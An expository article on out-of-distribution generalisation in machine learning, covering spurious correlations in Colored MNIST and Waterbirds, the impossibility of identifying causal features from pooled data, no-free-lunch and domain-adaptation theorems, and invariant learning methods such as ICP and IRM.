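# Inductive biases in out-of-distribution generalisation: why robustness depends on assumptions about which features are causal

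## What does it mean to generalise out of distribution?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning model to predict well on data from a different distribution than its training data. A distribution determines which examples occur and how often, such as which animals appear in front of which landscapes or which patients come to which hospital. The distribution changes for a model that reads lung scans when a second hospital starts to use it, and for a spam filter when spammers change their habits. The problem belongs to machine learning and statistics, though much of its vocabulary comes from the theory of cause and effect.

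*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives a standard example. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. A model can score well by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", but it will then fail on an easy picture of a cow on a beach. Similar failures occur in practice, not only in thought experiments. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) describes models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. These models usually answer yes when the sentences share many words, and their performance drops by over 25% on data where shared words no longer signal the answer.

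### Ordinary training and what it guarantees

Most such models learn from labelled examples. Each example pairs an input $x$, such as a photograph, with a label $y$, such as "cow". A loss function $\ell$ puts a number on how wrong a prediction is, and training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ (its internal numbers) to make the average loss over the $n$ training examples as small as possible:

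$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

This is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). "Risk" is the expected loss over the whole distribution. Nobody knows that distribution, so ERM minimises the average loss over the training sample instead, as Vapnik explains in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*. When there are enough examples for the model's flexibility, the two losses are close, so a low training loss implies a low expected loss.

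The argument holds only if every example, past and future, comes independently from one fixed distribution. A test on held-out examples from the same source checks only whether the guarantee held. Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018), in *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, call success on the same distribution "weak generalization", a form of interpolation between known points. They reserve "strong generalization" for success on inputs outside the range of the training distribution.

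A held-out test can look more reassuring than it is because researchers usually shuffle their data before splitting them into training and test sets. The makers of MNIST, a well-known collection of handwritten digits, gave both sets a similar mix of writers. Arjovsky and colleagues object that shuffling discards the record of what differed from writer to writer, which could show which patterns hold up under change.

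### Colored MNIST

The same group built Colored MNIST, a small artificial dataset in which ERM fails for reasons one can work out by hand. They labelled images of the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and images of the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped the label at random in 25% of cases. Finally, they coloured each image, with red standing for label 1 and green for label 0. How often the colour matched the final label depended on the environment, meaning a part of the data collected under one set of conditions. It matched in 80% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test environment.

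Digit shape therefore predicts the label with at most 75% accuracy in all three environments. Colour predicts it with 85% accuracy over the two training environments together (if they are equally large), but with only 10% accuracy in the test environment. Colour gives the lower training loss, so ERM is working correctly when it favours colour. Arjovsky and colleagues measured the ERM model's accuracy at 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test, where random guessing would score 50%. The same training on greyscale copies of the images gave 73.0% accuracy in the test. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, likewise found that the ERM model on this dataset comes close to classifying by colour alone.

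A model with higher training accuracy can even be less accurate after the distribution changes. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar shape-and-colour task with an adjustable link between colour and label. When colour matched the label in 98% of training cases, ERM reached nearly 99% accuracy in training but fell to 14% on data with the link reversed. A rule based on shape alone stayed at about 85% on both, however strong the link.

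### Causes stay put, effects do not

Why should shape keep its predictive value while colour loses it? The usual answer uses a causal graph, a drawing in which an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect. For Colored MNIST the drawing is short:

digit shape → label → colour

Each arrow stands for a mechanism, a procedure that computes the next variable from its direct causes and some randomness. An intervention changes one of these procedures, or its inputs, from outside and leaves the rest unchanged.

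The labelling procedure assigns a label based on the digit, then flips it with 25% probability. Changing the mix of digits changes the procedure's input, and recolouring the images changes what happens after it. Neither changes the procedure itself, so a 7 still gets label 1 three times out of four. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) states the general rule that the distribution of the label, given all its direct causes, stays the same under interventions on any variable except the label itself. This is because the equation that generates the label is the same in every environment and its noise is independent of the causes, so fixing the causes fixes the distribution of the label.

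*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) gives a less artificial example from biology: predicting how cells splice genetic sequences. The sequences differ between species, but the basic splicing machinery may be much the same in all of them, so a model that captured the machinery in one species might also work for others.

For an effect of the label the reasoning breaks down. To predict the label from colour is to run an arrow backwards, and Bayes' rule shows what that involves:

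$$P(\text{label} \mid \text{colour}) = \frac{P(\text{colour} \mid \text{label})\, P(\text{label})}{P(\text{colour})}$$

The right-hand side contains the colouring procedure, so changing that procedure alters the prediction. It also contains the overall frequency of each label, so the backward prediction is fragile even when the colouring procedure stays the same. In the environment with 90% agreement, the two labels are about equally common and a red image has label 1 with probability 0.9. Removing every digit above 4 leaves the relation between shape and label unchanged, but only a quarter of the remaining images have label 1. The probability that a red image has label 1 therefore falls to 0.75 (0.9 × 0.25, divided by 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75).

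Arjovsky and colleagues give a version with continuous quantities. A cause $x_1$ plus noise produces $y$, and $y$ plus separate noise produces an effect $x_2$. If $x_1$ and the noise in $y$ both have variance 10, the best linear prediction of $y$ from the two inputs puts a weight of 0.09 on the cause and 0.91 on the effect. At variance 20, the weights are 0.05 and 0.95. The best prediction from the cause alone has a weight of 1 in both cases. The noise in $y$ also changes, so only the average of $y$ given its cause is constant. If someone set $x_2$ to a million, the two-input prediction would be off by roughly 900,000, while the prediction from $x_1$ would be as good as before.

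Peters and colleagues warn that the rule can fail when a model omits some of the direct causes or replaces them with indirect ones. Suppose that rain makes roads wet and wet roads cause accidents. If a city heats its roads, it breaks the link between rain and accidents but not the link between wet roads and accidents. If speed also matters, even the link between wet roads and accidents will vary between districts with different speed limits, unless the model also includes speed. The rule also gives no protection when a change affects how the label itself is determined, as when a hospital revises its criteria for a diagnosis.

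### Causal, spurious and stable features

A causal feature is a direct cause of the label in the process that generated the data. A spurious feature predicts the label in training but does not directly cause it, and may stop predicting it elsewhere. A stable feature keeps the same relation to the label across the shifts under consideration, whether or not it is causal.

Features are often both causal and stable, but the two properties are different. Stability depends on which changes are being considered, while causation depends on how the data came about, whether or not anything changes. Wetness in the example above is causal but, taken alone, is not stable across districts with different speed limits. Colour in Colored MNIST is not causal, but it would have been stable if the designers had kept the same digits and the same 90% agreement between colour and label in the test environment.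 A model that used colour would then have done well.

Spurious features also differ in origin. Chen and colleagues distinguish features that are effects of the label from features that share a hidden common cause with the label's true determinants, and from features that are both. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) builds variants of Colored MNIST in which colour and label are correlated for different reasons. In one, colour is an effect of the label, and in another the two share a hidden common cause. In a third, the correlation comes purely from selection, because the designers were more likely to keep an image when its colour matched its digit. The correlation between cows and pasture also comes from selection, because the photographers happened to take their pictures where there was grass.

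The pixels of an image cause its label in some datasets but not in others, depending on where the labels came from. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that a person first intends to write a 7, and the intention then moves the hand that leaves the image, so the label causes the pixels. Kilbertus and colleagues argue that most machine-learning tasks likewise predict causes from effects. In a dialogue by Arjovsky and colleagues, one fictional student replies that people labelled most image datasets by looking at the pixels, so a model that imitates them predicts an effect from its cause. The other gives the example of an X-ray whose label comes from a biopsy of the same patient, not from the image.

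In Colored MNIST, the label is computed from the digit, so shape is a direct cause of the label by construction. The case for calling visible features causes is weaker for a photograph of a duck, because the bird has webbed feet as a result of being a duck. A rule that used only direct causes of the species could not use any pixels. An image classifier should instead rely on the bird's appearance, because that appearance is stable.

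### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

The other dataset that recurs throughout this literature consists of bird images. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of an existing collection of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl are labelled "waterbird" and all other birds "landbird". The background is either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

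A group here is the set of examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature, so Waterbirds has four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group the model handles worst. This measure is needed because small groups hardly affect average accuracy. A model could misclassify every waterbird on land and lose little more than one percentage point on average. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network with ERM and found 97.3% average accuracy on test images and 60.0% on the worst group. With a much stronger penalty on large parameters, average accuracy was still 95.7%, but worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3%.

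Colored MNIST reverses a correlation at test time, whereas Waterbirds keeps the same four groups and requires good performance on each, so the model has seen at least a few examples from every group in the test set. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023), in *Spawrious*, criticise Colored MNIST as too simple to resemble real images and Waterbirds for lacking unseen test conditions. The four Waterbirds groups are also coarse. When *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed which species made up the minority group, the worst-group accuracy of most existing methods dropped notably.

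### Inductive bias

If Waterbirds had no exceptions, so that every waterbird appeared on water and every landbird on land, a rule that classifies by the bird and a rule that classifies by the background would both be right on every training image. But they would give opposite answers for a duck in a forest. Both rules would have zero training loss, so ERM would give no reason to prefer either, yet training always produces a particular model. The method's inductive bias is whatever determines which one. Gordon and DesJardins quote Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition, "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. Bias in this sense is not necessarily a fault. It can come from the network's design, the order in which training finds solutions, or the images used in an earlier stage of training.

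Putting the exceptions back does not remove the ambiguity. A flexible network can fit the data perfectly by classifying by background and memorising the 240 or so training images that break the pattern. Something like this would explain the result of Sagawa and colleagues, whose ERM model reached 100% training accuracy in every group but misclassified 40% of the worst group in the test. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) presents a method that exposes the ambiguity by training several models on one dataset until they have similar accuracy on familiar data but behave differently on changed data. Its discussion warns that, in such a setting, a model's success after a shift may be accidental, due to an unstated assumption, and that the model can still fail at the next shift. More data of the same kind would not help, because training data alone cannot show which features are causal, a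 limit formalised in an impossibility theorem.

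## Why can training data alone not show which features are causal?

Two different causal processes can produce exactly the same data, so the data alone cannot show which process produced them. *ZIN* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a binary label and two binary features, which can represent the shape and colour of the digits in Colored MNIST. In the training data, the label is 0 half the time. Both features match the label in 63.75% of cases, only shape matches in 11.25%, only colour in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%.

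### Two stories behind one table

In story A, shape causes the label and colour is spurious. Colored MNIST is built this way. The label matches the shape with probability 0.75, and colour matches the label in 80% of cases in one environment and 90% in the other. The two environments are equally large, so the average is 85%.

In story B, colour causes the label and shape is spurious. The process picks a colour at random, and the label matches it with probability 0.85. The process then picks a shape that matches the label in 80% of cases in one environment and 70% in the other, or 75% on average.

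In both stories, whether shape matches the label is independent of whether colour does, so the probabilities multiply:

| Which features match the label | Story A (shape, then colour) | Story B (colour, then shape) | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.75 × 0.85 | 0.85 × 0.75 | 0.6375 |
| Only shape | 0.75 × 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.75 | 0.1125 |
| Only colour | 0.25 × 0.85 | 0.85 × 0.25 | 0.2125 |
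| Neither | 0.25 × 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.25 | 0.0375 |

The two stories use the same factors in the opposite order, so no statistic of the pooled data can distinguish them. More data from the same source would only reproduce the table more precisely. The stories differ within the environments. In story A, shape's match rate is 75% in both environments and colour's changes, whereas in story B, colour's stays at 85% and shape's changes. Pooling the data without recording which environment each example came from erases this difference.

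The choice between the stories matters once the spurious feature's relationship to the label changes. Suppose it matches the label in only 10% of test cases, as colour does in the Colored MNIST test environment. In story A, a rule that follows shape is then right 75% of the time, and a rule that follows colour is right 10% of the time. In story B, the shape rule is right 10% of the time and the colour rule 85%. Lin and colleagues also trained several methods on image versions of both stories, and each method that lacked environment labels did badly on one of the two.

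### The best guarantee is a coin flip

If the spurious feature's match rate at test time can be anything from 0 to 1, no rule can guarantee more than 50% accuracy in both stories, though one that combines the two features might do tolerably well in both. Lin and colleagues do not derive this bound, but it follows from a short calculation.

A predictor sees a shape and a colour and outputs a label, perhaps with some randomness. Both stories treat the labels 0 and 1 alike, so the predictor's accuracy depends on only two probabilities. It follows the features with probability $a$ when they agree, and it follows shape with probability $r$ when they differ.

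Now take story A with a match rate of 0, so that colour is always wrong. In 75% of cases shape is right, the features differ, and the predictor is correct with probability $r$. In the other 25% both features are wrong. They agree with each other, and the predictor is correct only if it contradicts them, which has probability $1-a$. The same reasoning gives the accuracy in two more cases:

$$\begin{aligned}
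\text{story A, match rate 0:}\quad & 0.75\,r + 0.25\,(1-a)\\
\text{story A, match rate 1:}\quad & 0.75\,a + 0.25\,(1-r)\\
\text{story B, match rate 0:}\quad & 0.85\,(1-r) + 0.15\,(1-a)
\end{aligned}$$

The sum of these accuracies, weighted by 1.35, 0.65 and 1 respectively, is 1.5 whatever $a$ and $r$ are, because the terms in $r$ cancel (1.0125 − 0.1625 − 0.85 = 0) and so do the terms in $a$ (−0.3375 + 0.4875 − 0.15 = 0). The weights add up to 3, so the weighted average is exactly 0.5, and at least one of the three accuracies must be 0.5 or lower. A coin flip scores 50% in every case, so no predictor can guarantee a higher accuracy across all three cases than a coin flip does.

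Studying the data first does not help, because a learning algorithm receives data from the same distribution in both stories. It therefore produces the same predictor, or the same random mixture of predictors, in both.

The bound depends on the new match rate being unknown. If the rate were known to be 10%, a predictor could guarantee about 55% accuracy across the two stories. It would have to contradict the features whenever they agreed, and follow shape about 46% of the time when they differed. That would be strange to learn from data in which two agreeing features are right 94% of the time. A predictor that always trusts agreeing features can guarantee only about 45%.

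### The general theorem

Lin and colleagues prove that the example generalises. Their Theorem 1 covers any data pooled from several environments, with causal features $X_v$, spurious features $X_s$ and a label $Y$, provided that $P(X_s, Y) \neq 0$. For such data, there is always a different set of causal features $X_v'$ and spurious features $X_s'$ that, with suitable noise, generates the same distribution $P(X, Y)$. The new causal set includes at least one feature that was spurious in the original process.

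The proof swaps the roles of the features and rebuilds the data in the new order. With one feature of each kind it has three steps:

1. Draw the spurious feature $X_s$ from its observed distribution.
2. Generate the label from $X_s$ alone, with the observed probabilities $P(Y \mid X_s)$. A function of $X_s$ and a random number between 0 and 1 can always do this. In the example above, if colour is 1, the function sets the label to 0 when the random number is below 0.15, and to 1 otherwise.
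3. Generate the old causal feature $X_v$ from the label and $X_s$, with the observed probabilities $P(X_v \mid Y, X_s)$ and a fresh random number.

By the chain rule of probability, the result has the original distribution:

$$P(X_s)\,P(Y \mid X_s)\,P(X_v \mid Y, X_s) = P(X_v, X_s, Y)$$

The rebuilt process generates the label from $X_s$, so $X_s$ is its causal feature. When the original process has several causal features, the proof reclassifies only one of them as spurious and treats the original spurious features as causal, along with the remaining causal features.

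This argument reproduces the pooled data but does not specify how the new environments differ from one another. This gap is usually easy to fill by letting the random numbers in step 3 follow a different distribution in each environment, as long as the differences average out over the pool. Similarly, the match rates of 80% and 70% in Story B average to 75%.

The proof also allows any function from causes to effects. A researcher who allowed only certain kinds of function might be able to rule out the rival process, but that restriction would be an assumption about the world. Lin and colleagues compare their result with similar limits in causal discovery, the study of how to infer causal graphs from data.

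### What does not follow from the theorem

ERM can still succeed. In the two-story example, it would rely on colour, the better predictor in training. This would fail badly in story A but be the best possible choice in story B, and nobody can tell from the training data which outcome to expect.

Some assumptions are still less arbitrary than others. The theorem guarantees that a rival process exists, but that process may be implausible. For photographs of cows, it might be one in which the pasture determines the species of the animal standing on it. Anyone who knows how such photographs come about can reject this. Similarly, we can be confident that Colored MNIST follows story A because its makers published how they built it. In both cases, the knowledge comes from outside the images and labels.

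Methods that claim to find causal features without environment labels must therefore rely on additional information or assumptions. Lin and colleagues suggest that these often come from inductive biases hidden in the algorithm, the model or the data, and they ask researchers to state these biases openly. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021), who propose such a method in *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization*, had already acknowledged that OOD generalisation is impossible without prior knowledge or structural assumptions, because one cannot characterise unseen environments.

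### The same ambiguity in graphs

Some models classify graphs, meaning networks of linked points such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, study artificial graphs made of two pieces. The stable piece disagrees with the label at the same rate in every environment, while the spurious piece's rate varies. Suppose the stable piece disagrees with the label in 20% of cases, and the spurious piece in 10% of cases in one environment and 30% in another. Both pieces then disagree in 20% of the pooled data, which would look the same if their roles were swapped. Any learning algorithm trained only on the pooled data must therefore fail in one of the two cases.

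In this construction, the process generates the label first and then generates both pieces from it, so neither piece is a direct cause of the label. Training data alone therefore cannot show which features are stable, whether or not they are causal.

Chen and colleagues propose two assumptions to restore identifiability, so that the data and the assumptions together would determine the answer. The first, "variation sufficiency", requires every spurious piece to change its relation to the label between at least two training environments. The second, "variation consistency", requires the stable piece to predict the label better than the spurious piece in every training environment, or worse in every one. Their formal condition is that two measures of uncertainty, one for each piece, are never equal. They write that variation consistency resolves the counterexample of Lin and colleagues.

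Stories A and B both satisfy the two assumptions and produce the same table, so the assumptions are not enough to tell them apart. In story A, colour matches the label in 80% and 90% of cases, always more often than shape, at 75%. In story B, shape matches in 80% and 70% of cases, always less often than colour, at 85%. Variation consistency does exclude the 20% example, in which the spurious feature is the better predictor in one environment and the worse one in the other. Choosing between stories A and B also requires knowing whether the stable feature is the stronger or the weaker predictor.

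The experiments in the same paper do not settle this either. The paper's method, GALA, reached 72.5% accuracy on artificial graphs where the stable piece matched the label in 70% of cases and the spurious piece in 90%, compared with 42.7% for ERM. But none of the four artificial datasets was the mirror image of another, so the experiments did not test GALA on two opposite causal explanations of the same data.

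### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert (1996) proved a well-known impossibility result in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, which reaches a similar-sounding conclusion by a different route. He compared learning algorithms by their errors on inputs outside the training set and showed, loosely speaking, that for any two algorithms, as many possible worlds favour one as favour the other.

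Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, explain the idea with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. Someone who has tasted six kinds wants to predict whether the other two are tasty. There are four possible answers for the remaining pair, and all four fit the six known results. Whatever an algorithm predicts, it gets both bowls right under one answer, one bowl right under two answers, and neither right under the last. Its average error is 1/2. The general statement for two labels is

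$$\mathbb{E}_{f \sim \mathcal{U}}\big[\text{error on unseen inputs}\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

for every learning algorithm, where $\mathcal{U}$ gives each possible labelling $f$ of the inputs the same probability.

The result looks less obvious when the data seem to follow a pattern. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) considers functions from the whole numbers 0 to 18 to the same range. Suppose we observe that a function sends 4, 8 and 11 to themselves. For each of the 19 possible values at 0, exactly $19^{15}$ functions fit these three observations, even though most people would guess that 0 goes to 0. One function that fits is $x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$, reduced to its remainder after division by 19, which sends 0 to 9.

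The success of simple functions on earlier problems does not by itself justify preferring them on the next one. Ebtekar and colleagues apply the same count to whole sequences of problems. Every possible next problem is consistent with the ones an algorithm has already seen, however many there are. An algorithm can therefore use experience to refine an inductive bias, but it must have one to begin with.

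Researchers often choose between algorithms by cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on part of the data and picking the algorithm with the lowest error on the rest. "Anti-cross-validation" picks the one with the highest error instead. Wolpert (2020) points out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that, across all possible worlds, each method outperforms the other equally often.

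Almost nobody concludes that the two are equally sensible. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that the uniform average treats every labelling as equally likely, which amounts to assuming from the start that nothing can be learned. Under that assumption, the labels of six bowls carry no information about the seventh. Sterkenburg and Grünwald do accept a weaker lesson, that no algorithm working from data alone succeeds everywhere, so each must have an inductive bias. Many standard methods, including ERM, also take a set of candidate rules as an input. Learning theory can justify ERM relative to that set, but it can't justify the choice of the set. In his later work, Wolpert treats the uniform average as a mathematical tool rather than a belief about the world, and holds that performance depends on how well an algorithm fits the problems that actually occur.

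### Why two plausible worlds are enough

The 50% bound does not depend on treating patternless worlds as plausible. Stories A and B are each a chain of three variables governed by the same pair of average probabilities, and they are equally simple as causal processes. This makes them much harder to dismiss than most of the worlds the no-free-lunch theorem covers, which a critic can reject on the grounds that, for instance, the real world favours simple rules.

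More data also weakens the no-free-lunch argument but not the two-story one. The no-free-lunch theorem concerns unseen inputs, so it no longer applies to the oatmeal problem once someone has tasted all eight kinds. The two-story example has only four inputs (the combinations of shape and colour), and a large training set contains each of them many times, but the right answer for an input changes at test time. When shape and colour differ, the label matches shape in about 35% of training cases. With a match rate of 10% at test time, that share rises to 96% in story A and falls to 2% in story B.

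A recent argument falls between these cases. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, also need only two candidates, in their case two smooth curves that nearly coincide on the training interval and separate beyond it. An example is a sine wave and a polynomial that approximates it between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. Suppose that one sees $n$ noisy points from one of the curves and must decide which curve it is. They prove that no test can guarantee a correct answer with probability above

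$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\varepsilon$ bounds the typical gap between the curves on the training interval, $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. If the gap is a hundredth of the noise, then 100 points allow a guarantee of at most 52%. With a million points the bound is practically 100% and no longer rules anything out. Stories A and B have no gap at all in the pooled data, so the corresponding figure is 50% for every $n$.

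The same paper shows that an assumption can greatly improve generalisation when the training data barely favour one function over another. A neural network trained on raw values of $x$ from the sine wave had an error of 0.3% on the training interval and 156% beyond it. An identical network received $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ as inputs, which built in the assumption that the curve repeats itself, and its error was 0.3% both on the interval and beyond it. Measured against the polynomial, the second network's error beyond the interval was 99.8%, so its success depended on the assumption being true.

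### Impossibility in domain adaptation

In domain adaptation, a learner has labelled examples from a source distribution and unlabelled examples from the target distribution on which it will have to perform. A spam filter might have labelled mail from some users and unlabelled mail from a new one. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examine three assumptions that might make this possible:

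- **Covariate shift:** the probability of each label given the input is the same in both distributions.
- **Similar inputs:** the two distributions of inputs are close, as measured on the regions where two candidate rules can disagree.
- **A good joint rule:** at least one candidate rule has low error on both distributions.

Earlier work had shown that even empirical risk minimisation (ERM) on the source data generalises to the target domain if the two domains have similar inputs and a single rule predicts well in both. Ben-David and colleagues prove that assuming covariate shift, where the inputs' distribution changes but their relationship to the labels doesn't, cannot replace either condition.

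Their proof also uses two worlds that the learner cannot tell apart. Closely spaced points on a line are numbered in order. Source examples fall only on odd-numbered points and all have label 0, while target examples fall only on even-numbered points. The two sets of inputs are similar because any stretch of the line contains nearly equal shares of both. Two possible labelling rules agree with all the source data, one giving every even point label 1 and the other giving every even point label 0. Covariate shift holds under both. Whatever the learner predicts, its target errors under the two rules add up to 1. For any learner and any sample sizes, one of the two rules therefore leads to an error of at least 50% with probability at least 1/2. To show that the inputs must be similar, the proof confines the target to a small part of the source's range, where mistakes barely affect the source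 error.

Ben-David and colleagues also test a popular remedy that gives more weight to source examples that resemble the target inputs. They describe two tasks with the same source data and unlabelled target data. As the samples grow, the error of the reweighted method tends to 0 on the first task and 1 on the second, while the error of plain ERM tends to 1 on the first and 0 on the second.

These theorems resemble the two-story argument in that unlimited data do not help. (Later impossibility results by Ben-David and Urner, which *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) summarises, instead concern how many examples a learner needs.) But in these theorems the source contains no labels for the target's inputs, and a critic could reply that neighbouring points usually have the same label. The two-story example has no such gaps, because the training data already contain labels for every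 combination of shape and colour.

In domain adaptation, the learner also sees unlabelled target examples. Adding these to the two-story example would not identify the right story. Shape and colour agree in 30% of test images in story A if the match rate is 10%, and in story B if it is about 21%. Environment labels on the training data would separate the two stories, but only because the spurious feature's match rate differs between environments. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that without such differences, the stable features can remain unidentifiable even with labelled environments and unlimited data.

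## How much do labelled environments settle?

Environment labels, such as the hospital or year each example came from, would let us distinguish story A from story B. Invariant learning methods use differences between environments to look for features whose relation to the target label is the same in every environment. Some methods check sets of predefined variables, while others train a network to compute stable features from raw inputs such as pixels.

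### Invariant causal prediction

Peters and colleagues introduced invariant causal prediction (ICP), which has three steps:

1. List every possible set of features, including the empty set.
2. For each set, test whether the distribution of the label, given those features, is the same in every environment. A simple version fits one linear regression to the pooled data and checks whether its errors have the same mean and variance everywhere.
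3. Report only the features that appear in every set that passes.

In gene-knockout data, for instance, one gene's activity varied more after knockouts of other genes than under normal conditions, so the empty set failed. Once the researchers accounted for a particular second gene's activity, the difference was no longer significant, so the set containing that gene passed.

The third step gives ICP its guarantee. If no environment changes how the label arises, the set of all direct causes ought to pass, and a test with error rate $\alpha$ wrongly rejects it with probability at most $\alpha$. Whenever it passes, every feature outside it drops out of the intersection. If $S^*$ is the set of direct causes and $\hat{S}$ the reported set, then

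$$P(\hat{S} \subseteq S^*) \geq 1 - \alpha$$

This holds no matter how few or similar the environments are, but $\hat{S}$ may be empty. With a single environment there is nothing to compare, so the empty set passes and ICP should return no causes.

The same thing happens on Colored MNIST, even if ICP receives shape and colour as two separate variables. Colour fails the test, both alone and together with shape, because how often it matches the label differs between the environments. Shape alone passes, but so does the empty set, because the two labels are equally common in both environments. The two passing sets have no feature in common.

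A change in the mix of digits would fix this. If 70% of the digits in the second environment were above 4, label 1 would occur in 60% of cases there, compared with 50% in the first. The empty set would then fail the invariance test, and ICP would report shape.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, note that the intersection of the accepted feature sets is often empty in practice. They instead give each set a probability of being the stable one, so wrongly accepting a single set does not leave the answer empty.

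Peters and colleagues also prove that ICP can find all the causes under certain conditions. In linear models with normally distributed noise, it can do so if researchers fix each feature, in a separate experiment, at a value other than its usual average. A single experiment can be enough if it acts on a direct cause that all the other direct causes influence directly and the model's parameters are not finely tuned.

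Causal effects that cancel exactly can keep several experiments from revealing a label's causes. Suppose the label is the sum of two causes plus noise, and the second cause equals minus the first plus independent noise with the same distribution as the first cause. The first cause's direct effect on the label then cancels its indirect effect through the second. Fixing either cause at zero, its usual average, leaves the label's distribution unchanged, so the empty set of predictors passes the invariance test.

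### Invariant risk minimisation

ICP needs a list of meaningful variables, and no pixel in an image is the variable "shape". Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which learns a representation $\Phi$, a function that turns the raw input into features, together with a classifier $w$ that turns those features into a prediction. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) describes it as a constrained optimisation problem, which one can write as

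$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e$$

where $R^e$ is the expected loss in environment $e$. The constraint requires one classifier to be the best possible for that representation in every environment at once. In Colored MNIST, a representation that keeps colour violates it, because the best use of colour differs between the environments.

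Each constraint contains an optimisation problem of its own, which makes the whole generally infeasible to solve, as *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) points out. Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a practical version called IRMv1. The representation now produces the prediction itself, and the classifier shrinks to a multiplier fixed at 1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big]$$

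The second term is a gradient penalty, weighted by $\lambda$. The gradient measures how fast the loss in an environment would change if one scaled all predictions slightly up or down. If the gradient is not zero, a different scale would lower the loss in that environment.

The penalty is easy to compute for Colored MNIST if we code the labels and features as −1 and +1 and use squared error. Predicting 0.5 times the shape gives a loss of 0.75 and a gradient of zero in both environments. The best multiple of colour is 0.6 in one environment and 0.8 in the other. Using 0.7 as a compromise gives losses of 0.65 and 0.37, with gradients of 0.14 and −0.14. The losses add up to 1.02 for this colour rule and 1.50 for the shape rule, so minimising the total loss, as ERM does, selects the colour rule. The colour rule's squared gradients add up to 0.0392, so the shape rule has the lower penalised loss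 once $\lambda$ exceeds about 12.

The rule that predicts 0 for every image also has a gradient of zero, and is the counterpart of ICP's empty set. But IRM minimises loss among the rules that satisfy its constraint, so it can keep shape where ICP returns the empty set.

Risk extrapolation, which Krueger and colleagues proposed in 2021, penalises differences between the environments' losses. In its simplest form, it adds a multiple of their variance to the average loss. The shape rule's losses have zero variance, while those of the colour rule above have a variance of 0.0196. The method assumes that the label is equally hard to predict in every environment. If one hospital's records contain more labelling errors than another's, even a rule based on the true causes will have unequal losses and be penalised.

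### What the environments have to do

ICP and IRM both assume that the way the label arises is the same in every environment. If 25% of the labels in Colored MNIST were flipped in one environment and 35% in the other, the rate at which shape matches the label would also vary, and both methods would treat this as evidence against using shape.

The environments must also differ enough to expose every spurious feature. Liu and colleagues show how this can fail with photographs of cats and dogs, each taken on grass or in water and signed by a photographer called Irma or Eric. There are two training environments:

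| Environment | Cats in water | Dogs in water | Cats signed by Irma | Dogs signed by Irma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Second | 90% | 10% | 10% | 90% |

The signature changes sides between the environments, so a comparison exposes it as spurious. The background has the same relation to the label in both and passes. Yet the possible test environments include one in which every cat is on grass and every dog is in water, where a rule based on background would always be wrong. (The animal itself identifies the label perfectly in this example, so a learner could do well without the comparison. With noisier labels, the background would be tempting.)

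Each training environment is a mixture. In the first, 90% of the photographs show cats in water and dogs on grass, and 10% have the backgrounds reversed. Separating these two groups would show that the background is an unreliable cue, so the data contained the necessary variation but the environment labels did not mark it. More generally, Liu and colleagues prove that features that are stable across all possible environments always pass in training, but others may pass too. Adding an environment does not help if the best predictor that has passed so far keeps the same relation to the label in the new environment.

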